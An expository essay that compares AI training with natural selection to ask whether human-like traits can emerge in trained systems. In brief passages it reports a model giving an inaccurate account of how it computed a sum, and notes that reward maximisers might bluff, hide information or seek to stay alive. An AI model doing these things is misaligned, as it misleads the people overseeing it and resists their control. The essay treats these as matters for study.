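# Trained rather than designed: human-like traits in AI and the limits of evolutionary analogies

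## Background: how AI systems are trained and how natural selection works

Modern AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, get their abilities from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs score well on examples or tasks. Nobody writes out how the system should do what it does. Natural selection is partly similar, since it produced complex animals without a designer, as variants that reproduced more successfully spread. Since at least 1950, researchers have used this resemblance, first to propose ways of building intelligent machines and later to predict how such machines will behave.

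Some of those predictions concern human-like traits. A trait is a lasting tendency that shows in behaviour, such as caution or curiosity. An AI system's trait can resemble a human one in the behaviour, in the mechanism that produces it, or in its origin, and it can match in one of these ways without matching in the others. For example, a system might act cautiously through a mechanism quite unlike anything in a human brain. Whether training produces such traits, and whether evolution is a good guide to which ones, depends on how training and natural selection work.

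### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each one takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on an output. A weight is the strength of one connection, and together the weights determine what the network does with any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network for images, whose first layers might detect edges and basic shapes while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The edge detectors form during training, without a programmer specifying them.

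Gradient descent is the standard way to set a network's weights. It measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect that error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

A single unit can show how one step of training works. Say the unit has two inputs, 1 and 2, each with a weight of 0.5, so its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5. If the right answer is 2.5 and the error is the square of the difference, the error is 1. By calculus, the error falls at a rate of 2 as the first weight rises and at a rate of 4 as the second rises, because the second input is twice as large. With a step size of 0.05, the first weight goes up by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. The new output is 0.6 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.0, which reduces the error to 0.25. This one step removes three quarters of the error without anyone having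 an idea of how the task should be done. Training a large language model repeats this arithmetic for billions of weights at once, over a very large number of steps.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Language models usually go through several stages of training. In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of mostly human text and predicts each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Because the correct answer is already in the text, nobody has to label anything, and the amount of training text can be enormous. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate versions of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on 100 billion tokens of text that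 strengthened mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then on long documents.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably behave like an assistant. The base model already has inclinations, though. A model predicts human writing better if it picks up a good deal about how people reason, argue and excuse themselves, so it can acquire human-like tendencies before any grader has scored its behaviour. Later stages of training then work on these tendencies.

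Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller and more selective set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, each example pairs a prompt with a response, and the model learns to predict the response. Direct preference optimisation instead uses two responses to the same prompt and shifts the model towards the one marked as better in the developers' data.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a grader gives each one a reward, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so the model doesn't need a response to copy. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates human judgements, or, for mathematics and code, a fixed rule that checks the answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides the work between a generator, which produces the attempts, and a trainer, which uses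 them to update the weights, and reports that the generator takes most of the time and energy.

Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and solves it twice. In common versions of reinforcement learning, the update raises the probability of everything in the two successful attempts relative to the six failures, including habits of reasoning that were present but did not help. If all eight attempts succeed, they get the same score, so there is no basis for favoring one over another. The Olmo developers therefore removed problems that their model already solved too often.

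The order of the training stages varies, and some models skip a stage. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their finished versions, includes Apertus 1.5, which went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, and a variant of Olmo 3 that skipped supervised fine-tuning. The proportion of training spent on each stage also varies. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, building the base model took about 47 days and the later stages about nine, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from the later stages and from extra computation when models are used.

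### Natural selection and fitness

In 1978, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (inheritance), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differences in reproduction). When all three hold over many generations, variants that reproduce more usually become more common, and small improvements can add up to something as intricate as an eye. Because the principles do not mention genes, philosophers have asked whether the immune system or the spread of ideas also qualifies. The same question applies to AI training, though answering it properly takes some mathematics.

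The peppered moth shows the three principles at work within a human lifetime. The moths come in a pale and a dark form, and the difference is inherited through a single gene. Dark moths became common in Britain when soot blackened the trees, and rare again as the air cleared. Over six years, the biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden, let them settle on branches overnight, and checked which ones had disappeared four hours after sunrise. He died before publishing the results, and Cook, Grant and colleagues analysed his data in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (2012). The daily survival rate of dark moths was about 91% of the rate for pale ones (plausible range 84 to 97%), and Majerus saw birds eat roughly a quarter of the moths that disappeared. Between 2001 and 2007, the dark share of the local population fell from 12% to 1%. A decline that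 fast implies a disadvantage of about 10 to 20% per generation, and 9% lower daily survival over a life of several days is enough to explain it.

In this garden the pale moths had the higher fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes a wide consensus among philosophers that fitness is a probabilistic tendency to leave offspring. This is different from strength or health, and not quite the same as the number of offspring. If fitness were that number, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition and would explain nothing. A pale moth on a clean branch has the tendency even if a robin happens to find it.

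An animal can also spread its genes by helping relatives, who carry copies of many of them. Inclusive genetic fitness therefore counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness, written *r*, is the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping others can spread when *r* × *b* > *c*, where *b* is how much the help increases the recipient's reproduction and *c* is how much it reduces the helper's.

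Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, tested this rule on small birds in a valley in Sheffield. Predators destroy most of the nests, and some birds that lose theirs late in the season help feed another pair's chicks, often a relative's. One extra helper adds about 0.29 young males to the next year's breeding population. The helper's average relatedness to the brood is 0.16, which gives a benefit of 0.047, and the improved survival of the chicks' father brings the total to 0.048. Helping also appears to lower the helper's own chance of surviving the year from 0.79 to 0.56, which gives a loss of 0.029. The benefit is about two thirds larger than the loss.

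The cost of helping is less certain than the benefit. Helpers survived exactly as often as failed breeders who had no relatives to help, and the estimate of 0.79 depends on assuming that helpers were already stronger birds. The birds recognise kin by calls they learn while young, without working out any of these quantities, and a substantial proportion feed unrelated chicks. Inclusive fitness measures what spreads through natural selection, but animals need not want it, and people generally do not pursue it either.

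### What people design and what training produces

Developers make several choices that shape the trained model. They choose the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and layers. They also choose the data. The Olmo team, for example, mixed its pretraining text from a pool of nine trillion tokens, and put instructions and worked reasoning into a later part of the base model's training to prepare it for the stages that followed. Developers choose the grader too, and therefore the reward. Some also write guidelines on how the model should behave, and use them to produce training examples or to instruct the grader.

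Nobody writes a model's weights or the inner workings that result from them. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model uses two parallel paths that no engineer planned. One estimates the rough size of the sum and the other determines the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When a user asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1, as schools teach. This explanation resembles a human one, presumably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's writing, but it does not match how the model computed the sum.

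The evidence from such studies is partial. Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and it took people hours to understand the computation behind a few dozen words. But this difficulty is a sign of how little of the model's internal structure anyone designed. A developer is in some ways like a dog breeder, who greatly influences the result without designing the dog's brain.

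### The case for learning over hand-building

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) arrived at the idea of a learning machine partly by estimating the labour needed to program a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation. He doubted that such a machine would need more than a billion binary digits of storage, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they never had to discard any work, so he wrote that a faster method "seems desirable".

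Turing proposed writing a program for the mind of a child and then educating it. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would have to try several and see which learned best. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

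He expected this to go faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages, and an intelligent experimenter can speed it up. The experimenter is also not limited to random mutations. If he can trace the cause of a weakness, he can probably think of a change that would fix it.

Turing compared the choice between child machines to evolution. He treated the education of each machine separately, and suggested using instructions in language as well as rewards and punishments, since rewards alone carry too little information. In current practice, his experimenter corresponds best to developers who try out architectures and training recipes. The Olmo team, for example, ran each of its later stages several times with different settings. Gradient descent on the weights looks more like the education of a single machine, but it automatically calculates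 which change to each weight would reduce the error, a task Turing left to the experimenter's intelligence. Anyone who likens training to evolution therefore needs to specify which of these two processes they mean. Turing also foresaw that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine.

Nearly seventy years later, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), based on the history of AI research, that learning and search beat hand-built knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems with built-in knowledge of words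 and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors. Sutton argues that in each case built-in knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while computation kept getting cheaper. He concludes that developers should build in only the methods for discovering things, rather than what people have already discovered.

Sutton's historical argument is mostly persuasive, although he chose the examples himself, and learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory. It gives a practical reason to expect that developers will go on training systems whose workings they have not designed. It is less useful for predicting whether those systems will resemble people. Language models follow Sutton's recommendation only partly, because developers do not hand-code human knowledge into them but do pretrain them on data that contain an enormous amount of it.

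### The argument in four steps

These facts about training lead to an argument that human-like traits can appear in AI without anyone intending them:

1. Nobody designs the workings of a trained system in detail.
2. Training keeps what succeeds across the situations in which it takes place.
3. Some human-like traits succeed across many situations.
4. Such traits may therefore appear in a trained system though nobody put them in.

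The claim about design is the best supported, at least for present systems. The claim about what training keeps is a simplification, because an update can also strengthen habits that merely accompany success, and a system's starting tendencies limit what training can strengthen. Most of the disagreement is about which human-like traits succeed widely, and in which kinds of training. The conclusion is only that such traits may appear. Finding one in a language model would not by itself confirm the argument, because the model could have learned the trait from human text.

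A separate argument, from analogy, holds that natural selection shaped animals, that training resembles natural selection, and that what happened in evolution will therefore happen in AI. On this reasoning, trained systems will try to stay alive because animals do. The four steps rest on facts about training and about the tasks themselves, so they do not need this analogy. An argument from analogy is only as strong as the resemblance in the particular respects that produced the trait. Animals that avoided death left more offspring, so anyone who predicts the same avoidance in a neural network has to show what in its training would likewise favor it.

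## Can human-like traits arise without being designed in?

The four-step argument assumes that human-like traits can appear without a designer. Whether they can depends partly on what counts as human-like.

### What counts as a human-like trait

A trait is human-like in behaviour if, across a stated range of situations, the system tends to act as a person with that trait would. It is human-like in mechanism if the process that produces the behaviour works as the human one does, at a stated level of detail. It is human-like in origin if similar causes produced it, such as solving the same kind of problem under the same kind of pressure. A trait copied from human text is a mixed case, because it comes from human behaviour but the system may never have faced the problem that gave people the trait.

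All three kinds of likeness come in degrees, even among animals. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give the example of eyes, which differ greatly in anatomy between humans, octopuses and fruit flies. But all of these eyes use proteins called opsins, and the animals share control genes inherited from a common ancestor, so their eyes did not originate entirely independently. An octopus that uses tools may also have a brain organised very differently from a human's, in ways that nobody has yet observed.

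The likeness between a program's behaviour and a human trait can be narrow. Commentators may call a chess program bold if it often gives up its queen to force checkmate, as a human master might. But boldness in a person is a willingness to take risks in many parts of life. The program's tendency is limited to chess, and it takes no risk if it has calculated every reply through to checkmate.

Caution is a closer match. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, plays safe when it is ahead. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. A quiet move with a 95% chance of a narrow win therefore has an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while an ambitious move with a 90% chance of a crushing win has an expected reward of only 0.80. Human players also protect a lead because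 only the result counts, so their caution has partly the same origin, although this calculation does not require a fear of losing.

A chatbot's apology has the right words mostly because its training text included people's apologies. A sincere human apology usually comes with regret and an effort not to repeat the mistake. Anyone can check whether the chatbot repeats the mistake, but checking for regret requires agreeing on what regret is and then examining the mechanism that produced the apology.

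Planning is defined partly by its mechanism. To plan is to represent the outcomes of several possible actions and choose an action by comparing them. A chess program that searches through possible moves plans in this sense, while a spider that hunts from birth prepares for the future but may not compare outcomes at all.

Envy is the hardest of these cases. An envious person compares their position with someone else's, feels pain at the difference, and may try to spoil the other's advantage even if doing so harms them too. If a system's reward depended on its rank among competitors, training could produce envious behaviour, both the comparing and the spoiling. The behaviour alone cannot settle whether the system would also feel pain, because that is a question about consciousness. From here on, "human-like" refers to behaviour unless the text says otherwise.

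### The argument for possibility

The argument has one premise and two inferences:

1. An unguided physical process produced human minds, with all their traits.
2. So no human trait needs a designer's insight in order to exist.
3. So the lack of a designer does not by itself rule out any of these traits in a trained system.

Masley (2026) argues in *The unlearned lessons of evolution* that if evolution was unguided, every part of how people think and act came from physical parts, in small steps, through a process without goals. Nothing outside that process added information. Masley thinks many people who accept evolution have not absorbed this, and still talk as if "real" understanding or creativity were something more than a complex interplay of physical parts.

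He supports the premise with arguments from physics and biology. If a non-physical mind acted on a neuron, it would create energy or momentum from nothing, which would violate some of the best-tested laws in science. Natural selection would also have had trouble using anything non-physical, because its effect on bodies would have to be strong enough for genes to exploit but too weak for any physicist to have detected. People who believe in an immaterial soul will reject the premise, but it is not very controversial among scientists and most philosophers.

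The step from the premise to the second claim seems sound. Parents and teachers cultivate some traits on purpose, such as punctuality, but their own minds came from the same unguided process, so there was no designer at the start. The second claim does not imply that such traits arise easily, since natural selection took billions of years and acted across a whole planet.

Humans can be curious and deceitful although nobody designed them to be, so the lack of a designer does not rule out a trait. This answers the common argument that an AI system cannot really be curious or deceitful because nobody programmed it to be. An AI system may still lack a human trait for other reasons. Its network may be too small, or its training may never include a situation in which the trait matters. Gradient descent may be unable to reach some arrangements that natural selection reached. Some philosophers also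 think that feelings depend on living tissue, in which case a computer could at most have the behaviour that goes with them.

### Is reward enough?

Silver, Richard Sutton and colleagues, all then at the AI company DeepMind, make a much stronger claim. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, social intelligence and language, can be understood as serving the single goal of maximising reward in a complex environment.

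"Reward Is Enough" defines the reinforcement learning problem mathematically. At each time *t* the system receives an observation *O*ₜ and chooses an action *A*ₜ = α(*H*ₜ), where *H*ₜ is everything it has observed and done so far. The environment returns the next observation, *O*ₜ₊₁ = ε(*H*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *η*ₜ), where *η*ₜ stands for chance. Each observation includes a number, the reward, and the aim is to maximize its total or average. The function α covers only the part of the system that makes decisions, and it has limited memory and time. Everything else, including the system's own body and any people nearby, belongs to the environment.

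"Reward is enough" argues that some environments are so complex that no system can collect much reward without certain abilities. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead thieves. This can hold even when the reward is arbitrary. A system that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might do better if it understood tides, persuaded people to help, or founded a pebble-collecting company.

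The same reasoning applies to each ability. Perception is useful because mistakes do harm, and how much depends on the situation. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is worse for a swimmer than for a walker. Other animals and people are part of the environment, so a system that can predict and influence them will usually collect more reward, sometimes by bluffing or hiding information. Language increases reward when it lets a system understand a warning, give an order or negotiate for food.

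This hypothesis describes what a successful system would have to be like. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that powerful systems learning by trial and error in rich environments will become like this in practice. They do not guarantee how much experience that would take, and they accept that the outcome depends on the environment, the learning algorithm and the system's built-in biases. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which learned Go openings, how to balance attack and defence, and much else about the game with winning as its only reward. They acknowledge that board games and their other examples are far narrower than the natural world.

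TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless, and criticized the paper for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the hypothesis. If an environment cannot be mastered without some ability, then anything that masters it has that ability, more or less by definition. The criticism applies less to the conjecture, which researchers can test by putting a learning system in a rich environment and seeing what it learns.

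Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. Animals and people have to weigh conflicting aims, such as food and safety, and the paper doubts that maximising one total will necessarily produce this ability. It recommends a separate reward for each aim, and warns that a powerful system that maximises only one number is much more likely to do harm. Silver and colleagues had already noted that one number can combine several aims with weights, but somebody has to choose the weights. If food and safety count equally, ten units of food with no safety scores the same as five units of each. A starving animal and a well-fed one also should not make the same trade between them.

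*Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation has been shown to work only in a limited class of applications and does not explain what we observe in people and animals. One difficulty is that an observer can usually invent a reward that a given behaviour would maximise. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) raises the related problem that rewards inside the agent can account for behaviour after the fact but are hard to test.

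An older claim is that reward can express every goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out the conditions that goals must meet for this claim to hold, without confirming or refuting it. The argument in *Reward is enough* does not depend on this claim, because it needs only that earning some rewards in some environments requires many abilities.

Even if its critics are wrong, *Reward is enough* gives much stronger support for the emergence of abilities than for the emergence of a human temperament. It mentions emotions only in a list of further topics for the reader to consider. The paper also says that artificial systems, with goals other than reproduction and different methods of learning, could develop "very different forms of intelligence".

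### The restatement in 2025

Silver and Sutton (2025) return to the idea more cautiously in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing only that there is "an argument" that a single reward may be sufficient for broad intelligence. They add in a footnote that the environment may contain people and the reward may come from human feedback. Instead of one fixed reward, they suggest using a second network to turn a user's goal into a reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the formula would be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction.

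They want rewards to come from the consequences of actions, because a system rewarded on a human expert's advance judgment cannot discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. For a cake recipe, the better signal is whether the person who ate the cake liked it.

Silver and Sutton's example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated around a hundred million more by trial and error, with a formal proving system checking them. It learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. This is evidence for the power of reward, although AlphaProof did not start from reward alone. It also shows that a system can have a human-like ability without a human-like mechanism. Silver and Sutton expect that human language is not the most efficient medium for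 thought, and that systems which move away from it may become harder to interpret. On their view, more learning from experience could make systems more capable but less human in how they think.

### Inherited wiring

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador objects that animals owe much less to learning than AI researchers tend to assume. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents.

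Natural selection favours such head starts. Zador imagines one species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth and another that starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up. If their adult levels are equal, the first species outcompetes the second, because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Learning is worth the delay when it leads to a higher adult level, for example when the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

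The genome is far too small to list every connection in a large brain. A fully connected network of *N* neurons has about *N*² connections, so listing those among a thousand neurons would take about a million numbers. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that genes instead carry compact rules for wiring. Newborn rats, for example, inherit the machinery for making mental maps and then learn particular places.

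Human-like traits could still arise without being designed in. As Zador himself says, innate processes arose through evolution, so nobody designed the burrowing instinct either. But his point does weaken the comparison between training a network and raising an animal, because much of what an animal can do was there before its first reward. A network that starts with random weights has to get from training both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Silver and colleagues concede that a newborn gazelle must run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, so this knowledge cannot come from its own experience. In artificial systems, they say, such knowledge would come from design.

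Language models have a third option, the starting tendencies they get from pretraining, which differ from an animal's instincts in content and origin. Some of Zador's comparisons are now out of date, such as his remark that networks cannot approach a four-year-old in language and reasoning, but the biological argument does not depend on them.

### Bodies and social life

People developed their traits in bodies that get hungry, tired and hurt, and among relatives, rivals and mates. Most neural networks have had no such body or social life. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* describes the typical network as a disembodied, passive consumer of data. These differences might lead one to expect that such a network could not develop human traits, or could only imitate them.

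In the mathematics of reward, a body counts as part of the environment, so a robot or a simulated animal can supply one. The environment can also contain other agents, including people. Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that its experience includes humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the best environment for evolving intelligence is probably not a close copy of nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning directly, without requiring fast reflexes. Exact copies would be impractical anyway, and robots that had to live and reproduce in real time might need millions of years to evolve intelligence.

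This reply works better for general abilities than for other human traits. Planning is useful with or without a body. Disgust at rotten food has an obvious function only for something that food can poison, and shame makes sense mainly for a creature whose standing in a group matters over years. An artificial system could still have such a trait, either by copying it from people or because its own situation posed a similar problem. But the more closely a trait is tied to having a body or a group, the more the objection should lower our expectation of finding it in an artificial system.

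### What our own existence can tell us

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both made versions of the argument that, since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. We cannot tell from our own existence whether that is true, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who asks the question would live on a planet where it did.

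How much this matters depends on a dispute about probability. Suppose a fair coin decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room, and someone finds herself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Her observation was certain under heads and had a 1 in 100 chance under tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are many people. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before she sees her room number, so the two effects cancel out and the probability of heads is 1/2.

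The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find this hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence alone does not show whether intelligence evolves easily, so they look for evidence that we were not bound to find just because we exist.

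Evolution has produced complex learning more than once, starting from simple nervous systems. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food. But nervous systems themselves evolved only once, and no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so evolving a nervous system or getting from complex learning to human-level intelligence could still have needed great luck.

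The timing of human evolution also suggests that it did not depend on a long series of lucky accidents. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all *n* hard steps happen in time, the chance that they were finished within a fraction *f* of the habitable period is about *f*ⁿ. Humans appeared roughly four fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period, if about a billion years remain. The chance of being this early is 0.8⁷, or 21%, with seven hard steps, but only about 1 in 5 billion with a hundred. This model assumes that the steps happen in sequence and are never undone. It also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

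Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. One success, however lucky, is enough to show that a designer was unnecessary. But because of the selection effect, we cannot simply infer from that success that it will probably happen again.

The computing power required is a separate obstacle. By one estimate, simulating 10²⁵ simple neurons through a billion years of evolution within a single year would take about 10³⁷ operations per second, while the fastest computer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Better methods could greatly reduce this requirement, but it was unclear whether they would do so by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Engineers do not have to rerun evolution, though, and those who train neural networks are not trying to.

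### From possible to likely

Downes (2026), in *Our minds did not evolve for AI*, grants that an AI could probably function the way an evolutionary account describes human cognition, but asks "why would it?" He says evolutionary limitations are a problem for the human brain and not for AI. This is partly right, but trained systems also have limits, such as finite memory and incomplete information. Training could favour a human trait if it is a good response to limits like these. Some other cause would have to produce traits that meet needs only animals have.

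A trait can be possible and still have almost any probability of appearing in a given system. Estimating that probability requires considering what in the system's training would favour the trait, whether the system could score just as well without it, and whether its starting tendencies already contain something like it. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. If training succeeds, the robot will almost certainly distinguish dirty plates from clean ones, because it cannot score well otherwise. It may learn to encourage children to make less mess, if there are children in the house and it can talk to them. It could also come to envy other robots, but nothing about washing dishes favours envy, and there is little reason to expect it unless the robot's designers built it on a model trained on human text.

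## Is training a form of selection?

In the biologist's sense, selection requires variants that differ in success and pass that success on. Some kinds of training come much closer to meeting this requirement than others. Training and natural selection both keep what works, but that similarity isn't enough to make training a form of selection, because a student who drops a bad study method also keeps what works.

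### Lewontin's conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gave an earlier version of the three principles of natural selection. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) calls this version perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. It requires variation, differences in reproduction, and that fitness itself be heritable, meaning that parents who leave many offspring tend to have offspring who do the same.

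These conditions are easy to meet, since any mechanism of inheritance will do and the variants don't have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster. Lewontin even applied the conditions to molecules. In one set of experiments, an enzyme copied strands of RNA in a test tube. When the mixture contained a substance that slows copying, the ordinary strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute.

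If RNA in a test tube can undergo selection, a computer program might too. The table gives the closest match for each part of selection in three kinds of training.

| Process | Variant | Copy | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithm | A candidate set of weights | A new candidate made from a successful one, with random changes | One round of testing and copying |
| Reinforcement learning | A way of responding, such as checking an answer before giving it | A later attempt that responds in the same way | One batch of attempts and the update that follows |
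| Pretraining | A possible next token | The same prediction when similar text comes up again | One update on a batch of text |

Evolutionary algorithms resemble natural selection most closely, because their inventors imitated biology. A program tests many candidates, keeps the better ones and varies them. Even these algorithms can differ from natural selection. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes a popular one called CMA-ES. Each round scatters candidates around a current best guess, then moves the guess towards a weighted average of the most successful ones. New candidates therefore come from a blend of earlier ones rather than from individual parents. The algorithm also maintains variation among candidates, whereas strong selection in nature tends to reduce it.

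Reinforcement learning fits the description of selection at the level of habits. A model's attempts at a problem vary and earn different rewards, and after the update its next attempts resemble the successful ones. But the update doesn't copy attempts. It changes the one set of weights that produces them all, so rewarding one habit can strengthen or weaken another that appeared in none of the attempts. In natural selection, by contrast, the survival of a pale peppered moth does not change the colour of its neighbours.

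Pretraining fits the idea of selection worst, because the model makes no attempts that succeed or fail. The text supplies the correct token, and gradient descent raises its probability even if the model would almost never have produced it. Imitation is a more natural description, though one can still call the possible tokens variants and say that only the correct one has any fitness. The same is true of supervised fine-tuning. The premise that training keeps what succeeds therefore comes closest to describing literal selection in reinforcement learning, and when developers choose which whole systems to copy and build on.

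### The replicator equation and the Price equation

The replicator equation describes how the share of a variant changes:

d*p*/d*t* = *p* × (*f* − *m*)

Here *p* is the variant's share of the population, *f* is its fitness, *m* is the population's average fitness, and d*p*/d*t* is the rate at which the share changes. A variant spreads if its fitness is above average. When change happens in separate rounds, a simple version of the rule is that the new share equals *p* × *f* / *m*.

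Suppose a model checks its work in 10% of its attempts at some problems. Attempts with checking earn an average reward of 0.9, and attempts without it earn 0.6. If we treat reward as fitness, the mean fitness is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63, and the share of attempts with checking rises to 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.63, or 14.3%, in the next round. Each round multiplies the odds of checking by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so after six rounds the model would check its work in 56% of attempts.

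The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, follows the average of a trait instead of the share of a variant:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

In this equation, *z* is the value of the trait in one variant, and *Z* is its average over the population. The symbol Δ means a change over one round. Relative fitness, *w*, is fitness divided by the population mean, so its average is 1. Cov is covariance, which is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. E is the average over the population, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a variant and its copies.

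For the habit of checking, *z* is 1 in attempts that have it and 0 in the others. The average of reward times *z* is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the product of the two averages is 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.063, so the covariance between reward and the habit is 0.09 − 0.063 = 0.027. Dividing by the mean reward turns reward into relative fitness and gives 0.027 / 0.63 = 0.043. If copies are perfect, Δ*z* is zero, and the share of attempts with the habit rises by 4.3 percentage points to 14.3%, as before.

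The term with Δ*z* allows for imperfect copying. If one in ten copies of a checking attempt lost the habit, this term would be 0.1 × 1.43 × (−0.1) = −0.014, and the share would rise only to 12.9%. For a neural network, this term would include the side effects of rewarding other habits.

As Frank states explicitly, the Price equation always holds because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Anyone can therefore apply it to training, but doing so does not prove that training is selection, and the equation cannot predict which traits will earn reward.

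### When policy gradients follow the replicator equation

The replicator equation is a stronger claim, and some forms of reinforcement learning follow it exactly. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. In a simple softmax policy, each action has a score *y*, and its probability is e^*y* divided by the sum of e^*y* over all actions. Training raises some scores and lowers others.

The policy gradient is the change in the scores that increases average reward fastest for its size. The ordinary policy gradient measures size by how much the scores change, while the natural policy gradient measures it by how much the resulting probabilities change. With very small steps, the natural gradient changes each score at the rate *f* − *m*, and the probabilities then follow the replicator equation.

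The ordinary gradient changes each score only at the rate *p* × (*f* − *m*), as Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) show in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. The extra *p* makes sense because a model that seldom tries an action has few chances to learn from it. For the habit of checking, the natural gradient gives an initial rise of 0.027 per unit of time, while the ordinary gradient gives 0.0049. Developers could make up for the slower rise with a larger step size, but rare habits would still be at a disadvantage. If the habit started at 1% instead of 10%, its growth relative to its own share would be slightly faster under the replicator equation and about eight times slower under the ordinary gradient.

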